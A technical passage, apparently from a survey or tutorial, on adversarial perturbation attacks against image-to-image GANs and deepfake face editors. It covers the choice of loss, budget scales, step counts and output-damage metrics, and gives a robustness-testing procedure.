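With FGSM, the choice of reference hardly matters. The results range from 0.32 to 0.41, and the "ideal" disruption is in the lower half. With I-FGSM, they range from 0.34 to 1.57, and pushing away from an image does at least twice as much damage as pulling towards one. A likely reason is that an attack with a target cannot improve further once the output matches the target. If the target is a black image, for example, the output ends up only as far from the clean output as an ordinary face is from black. An attack that pushes away can continue until the output values reach the end of their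 range.

Under I-FGSM, pushing the output away from the input did 8% less damage than pushing it away from the clean output. But it saves a run of the generator, because the tester doesn't have to compute G(x) first. For plain FGSM, it is the simpler choice, since it normally has a gradient at the clean image and needs no random start. The exception is a generator that barely changes the photograph, because the difference between G(x) and x is then almost zero, and so is the gradient.

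They also adapted the latent attack by Kos and colleagues, using a loss that compares the generator's internal features instead of its finished images. They tried it on each of 11 layers with ten-step PGD. The last layer worked best, with a squared error of 0.817, but the loss on the output image gave 1.365. Later layers may partly remove the changes an attack makes to the features, whereas a loss on the output measures the damage directly.

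### Why the discriminator's score is a poor loss

An attacker could take the loss from the discriminator, perturbing the photograph so that the discriminator gives the output a low score. Yeh, Chen and colleagues tried this in *Disrupting Image-Translation-Based DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks* (2020) and found that it had little effect.

The experiments used faces from CelebA-HQ. Four CycleGAN models turned smiles into frowns, made black hair blond, removed hair or added glasses. Two more models, based on pix2pix and its higher-resolution successor pix2pixHD, replaced the hair with a white mask and then filled in the mask with blond hair. The attack was PGD, with 100 steps of 0.01 and a maximum change of 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. That limit equals 51 on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file, so the experiments are better evidence about which losses work than about what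 an invisible perturbation can do.

The discriminator loss was −D(G(x + η)), which rises as the discriminator's score falls. Yeh and colleagues think this loss failed because the two networks had trained together. By the end of training, the generator had removed the large faults that the discriminator could detect, so the discriminator's gradient reflected only subtle differences between real and generated images. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits the ideal end of GAN training, where the discriminator returns one half for every image and its gradient is zero.

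Yeh and colleagues then trained a second discriminator, D′, to tell the original kind of image from the translated kind, such as smiling faces from frowning ones. The attack was supposed to use D′ to push the output back towards the original kind. (The printed formula pushes the other way, but the published example kept its smile, so the attack probably had the right sign.) The output also had patches of iridescent colour, like oil on water. They explain that D′ had learned about smiles but not image quality.

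This result also matters for tests on the random code z, where the discriminator's score might serve as a proxy for plausibility. A fully trained discriminator could be just as uninformative there, so a tester should check that its score falls for visibly broken images before using it as a loss.

### Distorting and nullifying attacks

Losses based on the distance between images worked much better for Yeh and colleagues. Their distorting attack pushes the output away from the original output G(x), and their nullifying attack pulls it towards the input x. On all six models, each attack did better at its own aim than either discriminator loss. The distorting attack visibly ruined the CycleGAN outputs and made the pix2pix models fail when they filled in the mask. The nullifying attack made the models return something close to the original photograph. In most cases the generator smoothed the perturbation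 away, leaving a natural-looking background.

A distorted picture makes it obvious that someone used an editor, while a nullified one looks like an ordinary portrait. Yeh, Chen and colleagues argued in *Attack as the Best Defense* (2021) for nullifying when the editor produces fake nudes. A distorting attack might damage only the background, which someone could crop away to keep the nude image, whereas a nullifying attack prevents the editor from producing one. Nullifying is also harder than fooling a classifier, because the whole output has to match the original photograph.

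The gradient for nullifying is 2Jᵀ(G(x + η) − x), which is usually not zero at the clean image, so FGSM can start there. However, a single full-sized step is imprecise because it moves every pixel by ε, even if the best perturbation would move some of them much less. The successful experiments therefore used many steps. Ruiz and colleagues used 80 steps of I-FGSM with a budget of 0.05 and a step size of 0.005. The attack reduced the squared difference between the photograph and the edited picture from 0.0215 to 0.000047, a factor of about 450.

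In a successful nullifying attack, the distance between the output and x should be small, and much smaller than it was without the attack. A tester who measured only the output's distance from G(x) could record a perfect nullifying attack as a failure. If the normal edit is a slight smile, for example, cancelling it completely moves the output only a short distance from G(x).

Yeh and colleagues also checked whether repeating the edit would undo the protection. They ran a portrait that had resisted the smile-to-frown model through the model four times in a row. It never acquired a frown, although small imperfections built up and the picture deteriorated. They show only one portrait, which isn't enough to tell how often the protection lasts.

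Yeh and colleagues also attacked the four CycleGANs at once by adding their losses together. The nullifying attack still worked on all four, but the distorting attack did less damage than it had on each model separately. They suggest that the nullifying losses are compatible because they all push the output toward the original photograph, whereas the distorting losses push in different directions and partly cancel. Someone protecting a portrait against several known editing models may therefore do better with a nullifying attack.

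An attacker who can only query the generator can still approximate the nullifying gradient. The attacker knows the difference image a = G(x + η) − x but can't backpropagate to find Jᵀa. Yeh and colleagues (2021) point out that an image-to-image GAN mostly keeps things in place, so each input pixel mainly affects the same pixel in the output. J is then close to diagonal, and Jᵀa is close to Ja. The attacker can estimate Ja by adding a tiny multiple of a to the input and measuring the change in the output. This takes two queries, while estimating the gradient one pixel at a time usually takes more than a million. Yeh and colleagues use the approximation only to guide a further search, which is sensible because it would be poor for a generator that moves or reshapes parts of the picture.

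### Squared error and other distances

The remaining choice is how to turn the difference image into a single number. Yeh and colleagues tried eight distance functions, four of them norms (ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ3 and ℓ∞) and four that raised the differences to the second, third, fourth or fifth power. They found that the second power, squared error, worked best. On the CycleGAN models, which were easy to attack, only ℓ1 failed, leaving a green spot on the lip in the black-to-blond model. On pix2pix, the ℓ2, ℓ3 and ℓ∞ norms were too weak to stop the hair from changing colour, while powers above the second disturbed the input image too much.

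These functions give different weight to large and small differences. Under ℓ1, every output value that differs from the reference has equal weight in the gradient, while under squared error its weight is proportional to its distance from the reference. Higher powers give even more weight to the largest differences, and the gradient of ℓ∞ depends only on the single largest one.

The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, so wherever the distance isn't zero, its gradient differs from that of squared error only by a positive factor, and the signs are the same. An attack that uses only signs should therefore take identical steps with either loss. The same applies to ℓ3 and its third power, yet Yeh and colleagues report that ℓ3 was too weak and the third power too strong. Something other than the formula must have differed, perhaps the random starts or the way their code computed the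 norms. They illustrate the comparison with example images and give no success rates.

Squared error is still a reasonable default. It has a simple gradient, it worked on every model in these experiments, and recent methods use it. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense* (2025), for example, raises the squared error between the outputs for the original and perturbed faces. But the evidence doesn't show that squared error is the best choice for every generator.

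A test for one kind of failure may need a different loss. Baek and colleagues distinguish between an edit that goes wrong, a face that loses its identity, and an output with poor visual quality. They found that measures of image fidelity and measures of identity often lead to conflicting conclusions. An attack could ruin the background but leave the person recognisable, or change the face slightly and defeat face recognition. Squared error tests only indirectly whether the output still shows the same person, so a face-recognition distance is the better loss for that purpose.

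Some methods for protecting portraits add loss terms that keep the photograph looking good. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense* limits changes to the photograph's structure and to its low frequencies, the broad areas of light and colour. Such terms make sense for someone who wants to post the portrait. In a robustness test, the budget ε already limits the change, and extra restrictions can hide damage that an attacker who ignores them could cause within the same budget.

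## Setting the size of the perturbation and the number of steps

After choosing an input and a loss, the tester must set the budget ε, which limits how much each pixel's value may change, and the number of steps the attack takes within that limit. Papers state ε in different units, so the same number can mean twice as large a change in one study as in another.

### Converting budgets to one scale

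An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most code rescales these numbers before passing them to the generator, either to the range 0 to 1 or to the range −1 to 1. To convert a budget back to the steps of an image file, use

budget in file steps = 255 × ε / (highest value − lowest value)

An ε of 0.05 equals 12.75 of the 255 steps between 8-bit pixel values when pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, but only 6.375 steps when they are scaled from −1 to 1, because that range is twice as wide. The step size of an iterated attack converts in the same way. Squared errors differ by a factor of four, so a squared error of 0.05 on the −1-to-1 scale equals 0.0125 on the 0-to-1 scale.

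The scale used by Ruiz and colleagues has to be inferred from their results, and is almost certainly −1 to 1. In one test, the clean and disrupted outputs of StarGAN differed by an average of 1.134 per value, which is impossible on a 0-to-1 scale. The photographs must use the same scale as the outputs, since one of the attacks compares the two directly. The paper's budget of 0.05 is therefore about 6.4 file steps.

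Two other studies help show the range of settings. *Deep Image Destruction* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) attacked 16 models that sharpen, colour, clean up or translate images, and gave its perturbation limit on the 0-to-255 scale. *Robust Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Chrysos, Kossaifi and Zafeiriou, 2018) ran a one-step FGSM test on a GAN that repairs damaged photographs of faces.

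| Study | Stated ε | Pixel range | ε in file steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysos and colleagues | 0.01 | 0 to 1, or −1 to 1 | 2.6, or 1.3 |
| Ruiz and colleagues, main tests | 0.05 | −1 to 1 | 6.4 |
| Choi and colleagues, main tests | 8 | 0 to 255 | 8 |
| Ruiz and colleagues, extra GANimation test | 0.1 | −1 to 1 | 12.8 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 0.2 | 0 to 1 | 51 |

The largest budget is at least 20 times the smallest, so a success rate means little without its budget.

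Some budgets can't be converted. *Anti-Forgery* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) perturbs an image in the Lab colour space, which separates lightness from two colour channels, one running from green to red and the other from blue to yellow. It changes only the colour channels, and its ε limits the size of that change. To compare such an attack with the ones in the table, a tester has to turn the perturbed image back into red, green and blue values and measure the largest change.

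The budget ε is also only an upper limit on how much each pixel can change. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full ε, while an iterated attack can change some pixels by less. Choi and colleagues found that the damage to the input image varied considerably between tasks and models even at the same ε. The typical change per pixel (the root mean square) is therefore worth reporting along with the limit.

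### What a single step finds

Ruiz and colleagues ran FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD on four kinds of generator. They tested StarGAN on 50 random CelebA faces with five edits each to hair colour, gender and age, for 250 tests. GANimation changes facial expressions using "action units", which describe movements such as raising an eyebrow. They tested it on 50 faces with 80 action units each, for 4,000 tests. Pix2pixHD turned 50 maps of labelled objects into street scenes. One CycleGAN model translated between horses and zebras, and another turned photographs into imitation Monets. Each was tested on 100 images.

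Every attack pushed the output away from the clean output. I-FGSM and PGD took 20 steps of size 0.01. The table gives the share of outputs that were disrupted, with the average squared error in brackets. Ruiz and colleagues counted an output as disrupted if its squared error was at least 0.05.

| Generator | ε | FGSM | I-FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 0.05 | 100% (0.332) | 100% (1.525) | 100% (1.479) |
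| pix2pixHD | 0.05 | 96% (0.118) | 100% (1.110) | 100% (1.084) |
| CycleGAN, horses | 0.05 | 21% (0.040) | 100% (0.242) | 100% (0.253) |
| CycleGAN, Monet | 0.05 | 22% (0.039) | 100% (0.802) | 100% (0.898) |
| GANimation | 0.05 | 0% (0.017) | 34.9% (0.046) | 30.4% (0.044) |
| GANimation | 0.1 | 1.5% (0.024) | 93.9% (0.098) | 83.7% (0.077) |

On StarGAN and pix2pixHD, one step was enough to show that the generators are fragile. On the Monet model, FGSM left 78% of the outputs below the threshold, so a tester who used only FGSM would have called most of them safe, but I-FGSM disrupted all of them with the same budget.

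FGSM is not a reliable way to rank the generators. It did almost the same damage to the two CycleGAN models, but under I-FGSM the Monet model's squared error was more than three times the horse model's. The percentage of images disrupted can also miss large differences between the attacks. On StarGAN, both attacks disrupted every image, but their squared errors differed by more than a factor of four.

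An FGSM test can show that a GAN is vulnerable to perturbations within a given budget, but not that it is robust to them. If the attack ruins the output, a harmful perturbation exists within the budget, however crude the method that found it. A failed attack shows only that one perturbation is harmless, out of the enormous number the budget allows.

### Why one step misses so much

A single step goes wrong when the gradient changes along the way. Part of that change comes from the loss, because the squared distance from the clean output is curved even if the generator is linear. This is why, in the previous section's two-value example, FGSM did about 70% less damage than was possible from an unlucky start. The rest of the change comes from the generator's nonlinearity.

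The GANimation results allow a rough check of whether the generator is linear. If it were, doubling the perturbation budget would double every change in the output and quadruple the squared error, from 0.017 to 0.068. The error under FGSM rose only to 0.024.

Another possible explanation for the gap between FGSM and I-FGSM is that the loss in these tests has no gradient at the clean image, so FGSM followed a nearly arbitrary direction. On StarGAN, this can't account for most of the gap, because FGSM fell about as far behind when the reference was the input, which normally gives it a proper gradient. For the other generators, it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the missing gradient at the start and how much from curvature.

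The best direct measurements of curvature come from classifiers. Many networks consist of flat pieces. The output changes at a constant rate within each piece, and the rate changes at the border. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) found a way to locate every border along a straight line between two images. They used it to test Goodfellow and colleagues' proposal that FGSM works because networks are too linear. In its strict form, the proposal requires an image and its FGSM version to lie on the same flat piece.

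The line from the original input to the FGSM-perturbed input crossed many of the classifier's linear pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. In one set of normally trained classifiers, the FGSM line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces as the random line, although about a quarter of the FGSM lines crossed no more pieces than the random ones.

Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the strict form is too demanding, because neighbouring pieces could have nearly the same slope. They therefore also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path, and found an average difference of more than 250%. In networks trained to resist attacks, the path crossed up to five times fewer pieces than in ordinary ones, which is hard to reconcile with the view that excessive linearity makes networks vulnerable.

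Yet FGSM had fooled the classifier on these same images. A step can raise the loss even when the linear approximation doesn't predict by how much, as long as enough of the gradient's signs still point toward higher loss. This fits the results on generators, where FGSM often did some damage but far less than the budget allowed. Whether generators are as nonlinear as these classifiers is an open question, since Sotoudeh and Thakur didn't measure any generators.

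The sign function also introduces an error by turning the step away from the gradient, as Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*. If the gradient is (0.5, 0.1), the sign step moves both values equally, in the direction (1, 1), which is 33.7 degrees from the gradient. That is still the best single step if the loss is linear. The error matters more for an iterated attack whose best perturbation lies inside the budget, because sign steps can jump back and forth across the target. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sign with a rescaled gradient and improved attacks on unseen classifiers by up to 27.5%.

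A nullifying attack on a generator has such a target, which may be why Ruiz and colleagues halved their step size for it.

### How many steps are enough

An attack needs enough steps to reach any perturbation within the budget ε. Starting from the clean image, a pixel's value has to change by ε to reach its limit. From a random start, it may have to change by up to 2ε, if it begins at the opposite end of its allowed range. The number of steps times the step size should therefore be at least 2ε, and preferably more, because pixel values change direction between steps.

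With 20 steps of 0.01, a pixel's value can change by at most 0.2. That is four times the budget of 0.05, but only twice the budget of 0.1 in the extra GANimation test. At the larger budget, if PGD's random start puts a pixel at one edge of the allowed range, every step must go in the right direction for it to reach the other edge. This may be why PGD fell behind I-FGSM in that test, at 83.7% against 93.9%.

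PGD can need more steps even when the number of steps times the step size is four times the perturbation budget. With a budget of 0.05 and a step size of 0.01, PGD disrupted 30.4% of GANimation's outputs after 20 steps. In a later experiment, Ruiz and colleagues kept those settings but ran 80 steps, which disrupted 68.7%. If the two experiments used similar images, most of GANimation's apparent robustness to PGD at that budget came from stopping the attack early.

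On StarGAN, by contrast, PGD produced a squared error of 1.365 after ten steps and 1.479 after 20, an increase of only 8%. No fixed number of steps suits every generator, so the practical rule is to double the number until the damage stops growing.

### What happens as the budget grows

Testing a single budget shows an attack's effect at only one perturbation size. Yeh and colleagues tested their four CycleGAN models at 100 equally spaced budgets from 0 to 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. Tabacof and colleagues had earlier found a nearly linear trade-off between perturbation size and attack success for VAEs, but in the CycleGANs a small change in ε could change the result abruptly.

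The damage from the distorting attack rose and then levelled off, a more regular pattern than the other attack showed. Yeh and colleagues suggest that GANs may have some inherent robustness, but the limited range of pixel values may be enough to explain the levelling off.

The curves for the nullifying attack were highly irregular and differed from model to model. In the model that turns smiles into frowns, the normal edit is slight, so a small perturbation was enough to cancel it. Larger perturbations moved the output away from the original photograph again, farthest at ε = 0.495, but even then the smile survived and the picture looked acceptable.

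That rise comes from a flaw in the attack, not from the generator's robustness. Any perturbation allowed at ε = 0.04 is also allowed at ε = 0.495, so the strongest possible attack can't get weaker as the budget grows. But PGD starts at a random point within the budget, and with a large budget it can start from an image buried in noise. A tester who sees such a curve should also start PGD from the best perturbation found with a smaller budget.

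The sweep provides little evidence about invisible perturbations. The budgets were about 1.3 file steps apart, so only six nonzero budgets were within the 8 file steps that Choi and colleagues allowed. If Yeh and colleagues also kept their usual step size of 0.01, each attack step was larger than the smallest budgets, and at those budgets the attack could do little more than move pixels between the budget's limits. Testing small perturbations requires closely spaced budgets at the low end and a step size that shrinks in proportion to the budget.

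### Generators that also take an instruction

StarGAN and GANimation take an instruction as well as a photograph, and the attacker may not know which instruction the user will choose. A perturbation that ruins the output for "add a smile" might not affect the output for "close the eyes". According to Ruiz and colleagues, GANimation is a difficult case because it produces both a mask that marks which parts of the face to replace and the new content for those parts.

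The experiment compared four ways of choosing the instruction during the attack, all with 80 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 0.05. The first used the instruction the user would give, and the second used a wrong one. The third cycled through the instructions, one per step. The fourth, the joint method, added up the losses for all the instructions before every step, which takes many more runs of the generator.

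| Instruction used for the attack | Outputs disrupted | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 45.7% | 0.053 |
| All, added together at each step | 53.8% | 0.062 |
| Right | 68.7% | 0.071 |
| All, one per step in turn | 75.6% | 0.075 |

A perturbation made for the wrong instruction still worked almost half the time, but a tester who used only such perturbations would have underestimated the danger. Switching to a different instruction at each step worked better than every alternative and took no more computation than an ordinary attack. Wang and colleagues also switch to a different facial attribute at each step, for the same reason.

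Cycling through instructions surprisingly outperformed using the correct one. Both attacks had the same perturbation budget, so the most damaging perturbation for any given instruction must do at least as much damage as the cycled one. The attack that used the correct instruction therefore failed to find the best perturbation, even after 80 steps. The changing loss may have kept the cycled attack from getting stuck, though Ruiz and colleagues didn't test this. Either way, 68.7% is a lower bound on how often a known instruction can be disrupted.

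The instruction mattered less for nullifying. A perturbation made for the wrong instruction still reduced the squared difference between the photograph and the edited picture by a factor of about 70, and the joint method reduced it by a factor of more than 1,000. The shared target probably helps, as it did when Yeh and colleagues nullified four models at once.

### Comparing the attack with random noise

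Any change to the input will change the output a little. A tester therefore needs random noise of the same size as a control, to find out how much of the damage comes from the direction of the attack's perturbation.

Choi and colleagues tested uniform random noise between −8 and 8 file steps. The noise degraded the inputs and outputs by similar amounts, whereas I-FGSM degraded the outputs much more than the inputs on every type of model except denoising models. Yeh and colleagues similarly found that random noise had no useful effect on their image-translation GANs.

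Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε changes the input less than FGSM does at the same ε. Its root-mean-square size is ε/√3, or about 0.58ε, while FGSM changes nearly every value by ε. Choi and colleagues allowed for this by also measuring the damage to the input. A simpler control is to add +ε or −ε to each value at random, which matches FGSM in both its largest and its root-mean-square change.

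In tests by Chrysos and colleagues, an ordinary GAN restored faces from photographs missing 25% of the values in each colour channel. Its outputs scored 0.803 for structural similarity to the correct faces, where 1 is a perfect match. With 35% missing, the score fell to 0.765. An FGSM step of only 0.01, applied to the images with 25% missing, reduced the score slightly more, from 0.803 to 0.756.

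The control also reveals a broken attack, such as FGSM started at a point where the loss has no gradient. If FGSM does no better than the control, that is a reason to check the gradient before drawing any conclusion about the generator.

### A procedure for the test

The following steps assume a distorting attack on an image-to-image GAN, with full access to the generator.

1. Choose several budgets in whole file steps, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16, and convert them to the generator's range. On the −1-to-1 scale, 8 file steps are about 0.063. Whole numbers are convenient because an image file can store them exactly.

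2. Fix the instruction, if there is one, and switch off dropout, as the CycleGAN test command published by Ruiz and colleagues does. Run each clean image twice. Any difference between the two outputs is the generator's own variation, and damage below that level means nothing.

3. Run the noise control. Add +ε or −ε at random to every value, clip to the legal range, and record how far the output moves. Repeat with several draws.

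4. Run FGSM. Compute the gradient at several slightly shifted copies of the image, apply the full step to the clean image each time, and keep the most damaging result. As a cross-check, run it once with the input as the reference.

5. Run I-FGSM with a step size of about ε/5, beginning with 20 steps. If the reference is the clean output, shift the starting image very slightly so that the first gradient isn't zero. Double the number of steps until the damage levels off.

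6. Run PGD from several random starts and keep the worst result for each image.

7. Repeat the attacks at the other budgets, scaling the step size with ε. At each new budget, include the best perturbation from the one below it among the starts.

8. If the generator takes instructions, test each perturbation on instructions it wasn't made for, and add an attack that cycles through all of them.

9. Check the results against each other. Damage that shrinks as ε grows, or an iterated attack that does worse than FGSM, points to a fault in the attack. So does FGSM damage no greater than the control's, unless the iterated attacks fail as well.

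10. Look at the perturbed photographs beside the originals, at full size. Then report the largest budget at which they still look the same, together with the pixel range, step size, number of steps and starts, instructions, and the result of the noise control.

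## Measuring how far the output has moved

A generator's output can be slightly off, visibly damaged or unrecognisable, whereas a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. Most measures of damage compare the disrupted output with a reference image, which, as with the loss, can be the clean output, the photograph or a known correct answer. The choice of reference image matters as much as the formula used for the comparison.

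### Counting disrupted images

The success rates in the previous section depend on a threshold that Ruiz and colleagues chose by eye. They compared StarGAN outputs with increasing damage and judged the distortions very noticeable once the mean squared error passed 0.05. On their −1-to-1 scale, this threshold corresponds to a typical error of 0.22, or about 28 file steps. On the 0-to-1 scale, it is 0.0125.

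Averaging the error over the whole image understates the damage when an editor changes only part of a face. Suppose the editor adds glasses that cover 4% of the image, and the attack changes every value there by 0.8 on the −1-to-1 scale and nothing elsewhere. The squared error is 0.64 inside the glasses but only 0.64 × 0.04 = 0.0256 over the whole image. This is below the threshold of 0.05, so the attack counts as a failure. The largest possible squared error is 4, so if the glasses covered less than 1.25% of the image, damage confined to them could not reach the threshold.

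This may explain part of the apparent robustness of GANimation, which edits only part of the face. Its average squared error under FGSM was 0.017. If all of that error fell within a fifth of the image, the average there was 0.085, well above the threshold.

In *CMUA-Watermark*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked HiSD, a GAN that adds glasses. The attack visibly spoiled the area around the eyes, but the whole-image distance was too small to count as a success. They therefore measured only the pixels that the normal edit changes by more than 0.5, and counted the attack as successful if the average distance between the clean and disrupted outputs in those pixels exceeded 0.05.

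The masked measure also works for nullifying attacks. If the generator returns the photograph unchanged, every pixel in the mask differs from the clean output by more than 0.5, so the attack counts as successful. But the measure misses damage outside the mask and is undefined when the edit is so slight that no pixel qualifies for the mask, so it is best reported alongside the whole-image error.

Two details of the formula matter to anyone copying it. Huang and colleagues print the distance without a square, and a distance of 0.05 is much easier to reach than a squared error of 0.05, which corresponds to a distance of 0.22. Baek and colleagues restate the measure with the square, but their formula builds the mask from the same two images that it then compares. Every pixel in that mask differs by more than 0.5, so the average squared error is always above 0.25, and a single pixel that changes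 this much is enough for the attack to count as a success.

The success rate can also depend heavily on the threshold. Huang and colleagues report an average masked distance of 0.05 and a success rate of 87% on AttGAN, another face editor. At a threshold of 0.1, the rate could not have exceeded 55%, because the average before rounding was at most 0.055. Testers should publish the average and spread of the distances as well as the success rate.

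### Quality against a correct answer

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the mean squared error in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(range² / mean squared error)

Here the range is the highest possible pixel value minus the lowest. A higher PSNR means the images are closer. If every value in an image changes by 8, the squared error is 64 and the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(65,025 / 64), or 30.1 dB. Doubling every error lowers the PSNR by 6 dB.

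For a single pair of images, PSNR contains the same information as squared error, so there is little point in reporting both. Unlike squared error, PSNR doesn't depend on the pixel scale, as long as the code uses the right range. Averages over several pairs can differ, though. If one output scores 40 dB and another 10 dB, the average PSNR is 25 dB, but their average squared error corresponds to only 13 dB.

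Neither measure distinguishes a harmless change from an ugly one. The structural similarity index (SSIM) tries to, by comparing brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and averaging the results. For one window it is

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightnesses, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, and σ₁₂ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows have the same pattern. The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the formula stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical windows score 1.

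Two changes with the same PSNR can have different SSIM values. In a window with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives a PSNR of 20 dB, and so does adding unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Brightening leaves the pattern intact, so SSIM without its constants is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.25 + 0.36) = 0.98. The noise leaves the mean unchanged but doubles the variance, which lowers SSIM to 2 × 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.67.

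When a correct answer exists, the tester should score both the clean and the disrupted output against it, as Chrysos and colleagues did with their restored faces. The drop in score alone can make a poor generator look robust. Suppose an attack adds a squared error of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, unrelated to the generator's own error. A generator that scored 30 dB falls to 19.6 dB, while one that scored 20 dB falls only to 17 dB, a smaller drop even though its output is still worse.

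### Output damage relative to input change

The same ε can change the input by different amounts, so Choi and colleagues divide one PSNR by another to get a vulnerability index:

vulnerability index = input PSNR / output PSNR

The input PSNR compares the original and perturbed photographs, and the output PSNR compares the clean and disrupted outputs. With a full 8-step perturbation, the input PSNR is 30.1 dB, so an output PSNR of 15 dB gives an index of 2. Random noise gives about 1 because it degrades the input and output by similar amounts.

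The index can reveal damage that a threshold misses. In the GANimation test, FGSM changed nearly every input value by 0.05, giving a squared error of 0.0025 and a PSNR of 32.0 dB. The output's squared error was 0.017, which corresponds to 23.7 dB, so the index is about 1.35. GANimation amplified the squared error almost sevenfold, even though no output counted as disrupted.

But the index doesn't measure amplification directly, because it divides one decibel value by another, and decibels are logarithms. An input at 30 dB with an output at 15 dB scores 2, and so does an input at 40 dB with an output at 20 dB, although the squared error grew 32-fold in the first case and 100-fold in the second. Subtracting the two PSNRs avoids this, since every 10 dB of difference is a tenfold increase in squared error. Choi and colleagues also plot input PSNR against output PSNR for six budgets from 1 to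 32 file steps, which shows more than any single ratio.

They also tried the index with SSIM in place of PSNR. The SSIM version ranked super-resolution models (which enlarge and sharpen images) as more vulnerable than translation models, the opposite of the PSNR version. Their explanation is that attacks on translation models tend to alter textures, which changes many pixels but bothers a viewer less than noise does.

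### Scores built from logarithms

Yeh and colleagues proposed a score for each of their two attacks, and used logarithms because people perceive changes roughly logarithmically. The distortion score is

log(output distance) / log(input distance) − 1

with negative results set to zero. The input distance separates the original and perturbed photographs, and the output distance separates the clean and disrupted outputs. Both are squared errors, but the paper doesn't say whether it adds them up over the image or averages them. The choice reverses the meaning of the score, because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative.

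The table gives a worked example of one attack on a 256 × 256 colour image, where the average squared error is 0.04 at the input and 0.25 at the output.

| Distance | Input | Output | Ratio of logarithms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all 196,608 values | 7,864 | 49,152 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Average per value | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 |

With sums, the score is positive when the output moved further than the input, as intended. Averages below 1 reverse this, so an attack that moves the output further than the input scores zero. The published scores for the distorting attack run from 0.14 to 0.20, which suggests that Yeh and colleagues used sums. Sums also depend on image size, so the same damage per pixel would score 0.18 instead of 0.20 at 512 × 512.

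Their similarity score, for nullifying attacks, is

(log(normal edit))² / (log(remaining edit) × log(input distance)) − 1

again with a minimum of zero. The normal edit is the squared distance between the photograph and the clean output, and the remaining edit is the distance between the photograph and the output after the attack. Even with sums, the score breaks down when the attack works almost perfectly. Suppose the normal edit is 17,695 and the input distance is 1,966. If the remaining edit is also 1,966, the score is 0.66. At 1.1 the score jumps to 131, and at 0.9 the logarithm turns negative and the score drops to zero.

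The score is also higher for generators that make large edits. It was 0.41 for the model that removes hair but 0.02 for the one that turns smiles into frowns, although the nullifying attack worked on both. A simpler measure is the remaining edit divided by the normal edit. This fraction is the same whether the differences are summed or averaged, and it doesn't depend on the pixel scale. For the nullifying attack by Ruiz and colleagues, it is about 0.2%.

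### Perceptual distance and identity

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares images using a neural network trained on other tasks. The network converts each image into features at several layers. LPIPS multiplies the feature differences by learned weights, squares them, adds up the squares at each position, averages over positions and sums over layers. Suppose a toy network has one layer, two positions and two features, and the features differ by 0.4 and −0.8 at one position and match at the other. With weights of 0.5 and 0.25, the weighted differences are 0.2 and −0.2. Their squares add up to 0.08, and averaging over both positions gives an LPIPS distance of 0.04.

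LPIPS usually matches human judgments of similarity better than squared error does, but an attacker can fool it like any other network. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used 12,227 sets of three images, each with a reference and two distorted versions, for which all the human raters had agreed which version was closer to the reference. They perturbed the closer version until the metric rated the other one as closer. FGSM and PGD could reverse the ranking for every metric tested, including traditional ones, with changes people would hardly notice. *R-LPIPS* (2023) similarly reports that perturbations of at most 0.05 gave large LPIPS distances between images with the same content, and proposes an adversarially trained version that resists them.

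An attack that uses LPIPS as its loss may therefore raise LPIPS without doing much visible damage. The tester should measure the result with a metric other than the loss the attack maximised. This matters less for squared error, which can't rise unless the pixels really change, though the change may be harmless, such as a shift in brightness.

For faces, a tester can also measure the identity distance. A face-recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, so their distance is 0.04, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so their distance is 1. Pixel and identity measures often give conflicting results, so a tester should report both. An identity distance means little if the output no longer contains a face, so the tester should also record how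 often a face detector finds none.

Baek and colleagues also describe a combined success rate from Shim and Yoon (2025), which counts an attack as successful if the squared error exceeds 0.05, the identity distance exceeds 0.6 or LPIPS exceeds 0.35. The combined rate is therefore never lower than the rate for any one of these measures, and it doesn't distinguish between kinds of damage.

Sometimes an attack can be measured by whether it achieves its practical purpose. Huang and colleagues wanted to stop edited faces from passing liveness checks, which apps use to confirm that a camera is looking at a real person. On AGGAN, another face editor, their perturbation succeeded on 99.88% of images by the masked measure. But the share of outputs that a liveness detector accepted with high confidence, which is the more relevant result for preventing fake accounts, fell only from 65.88% to 55.52%.

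### Why FID is a poor measure of an attack

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images, not two images. It passes every image through Inception v3, an image classifier, and summarises the features of each set by their means μ and covariances Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, FID reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

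FID doesn't record which output belongs to which photograph. Suppose two clean outputs have feature values of 1 and 3, and an attack swaps them. Each output is now wrong by 2, but the set still has the same mean and spread, so FID is zero. An attack that made an image editor return someone else's face every time could still leave FID at zero.

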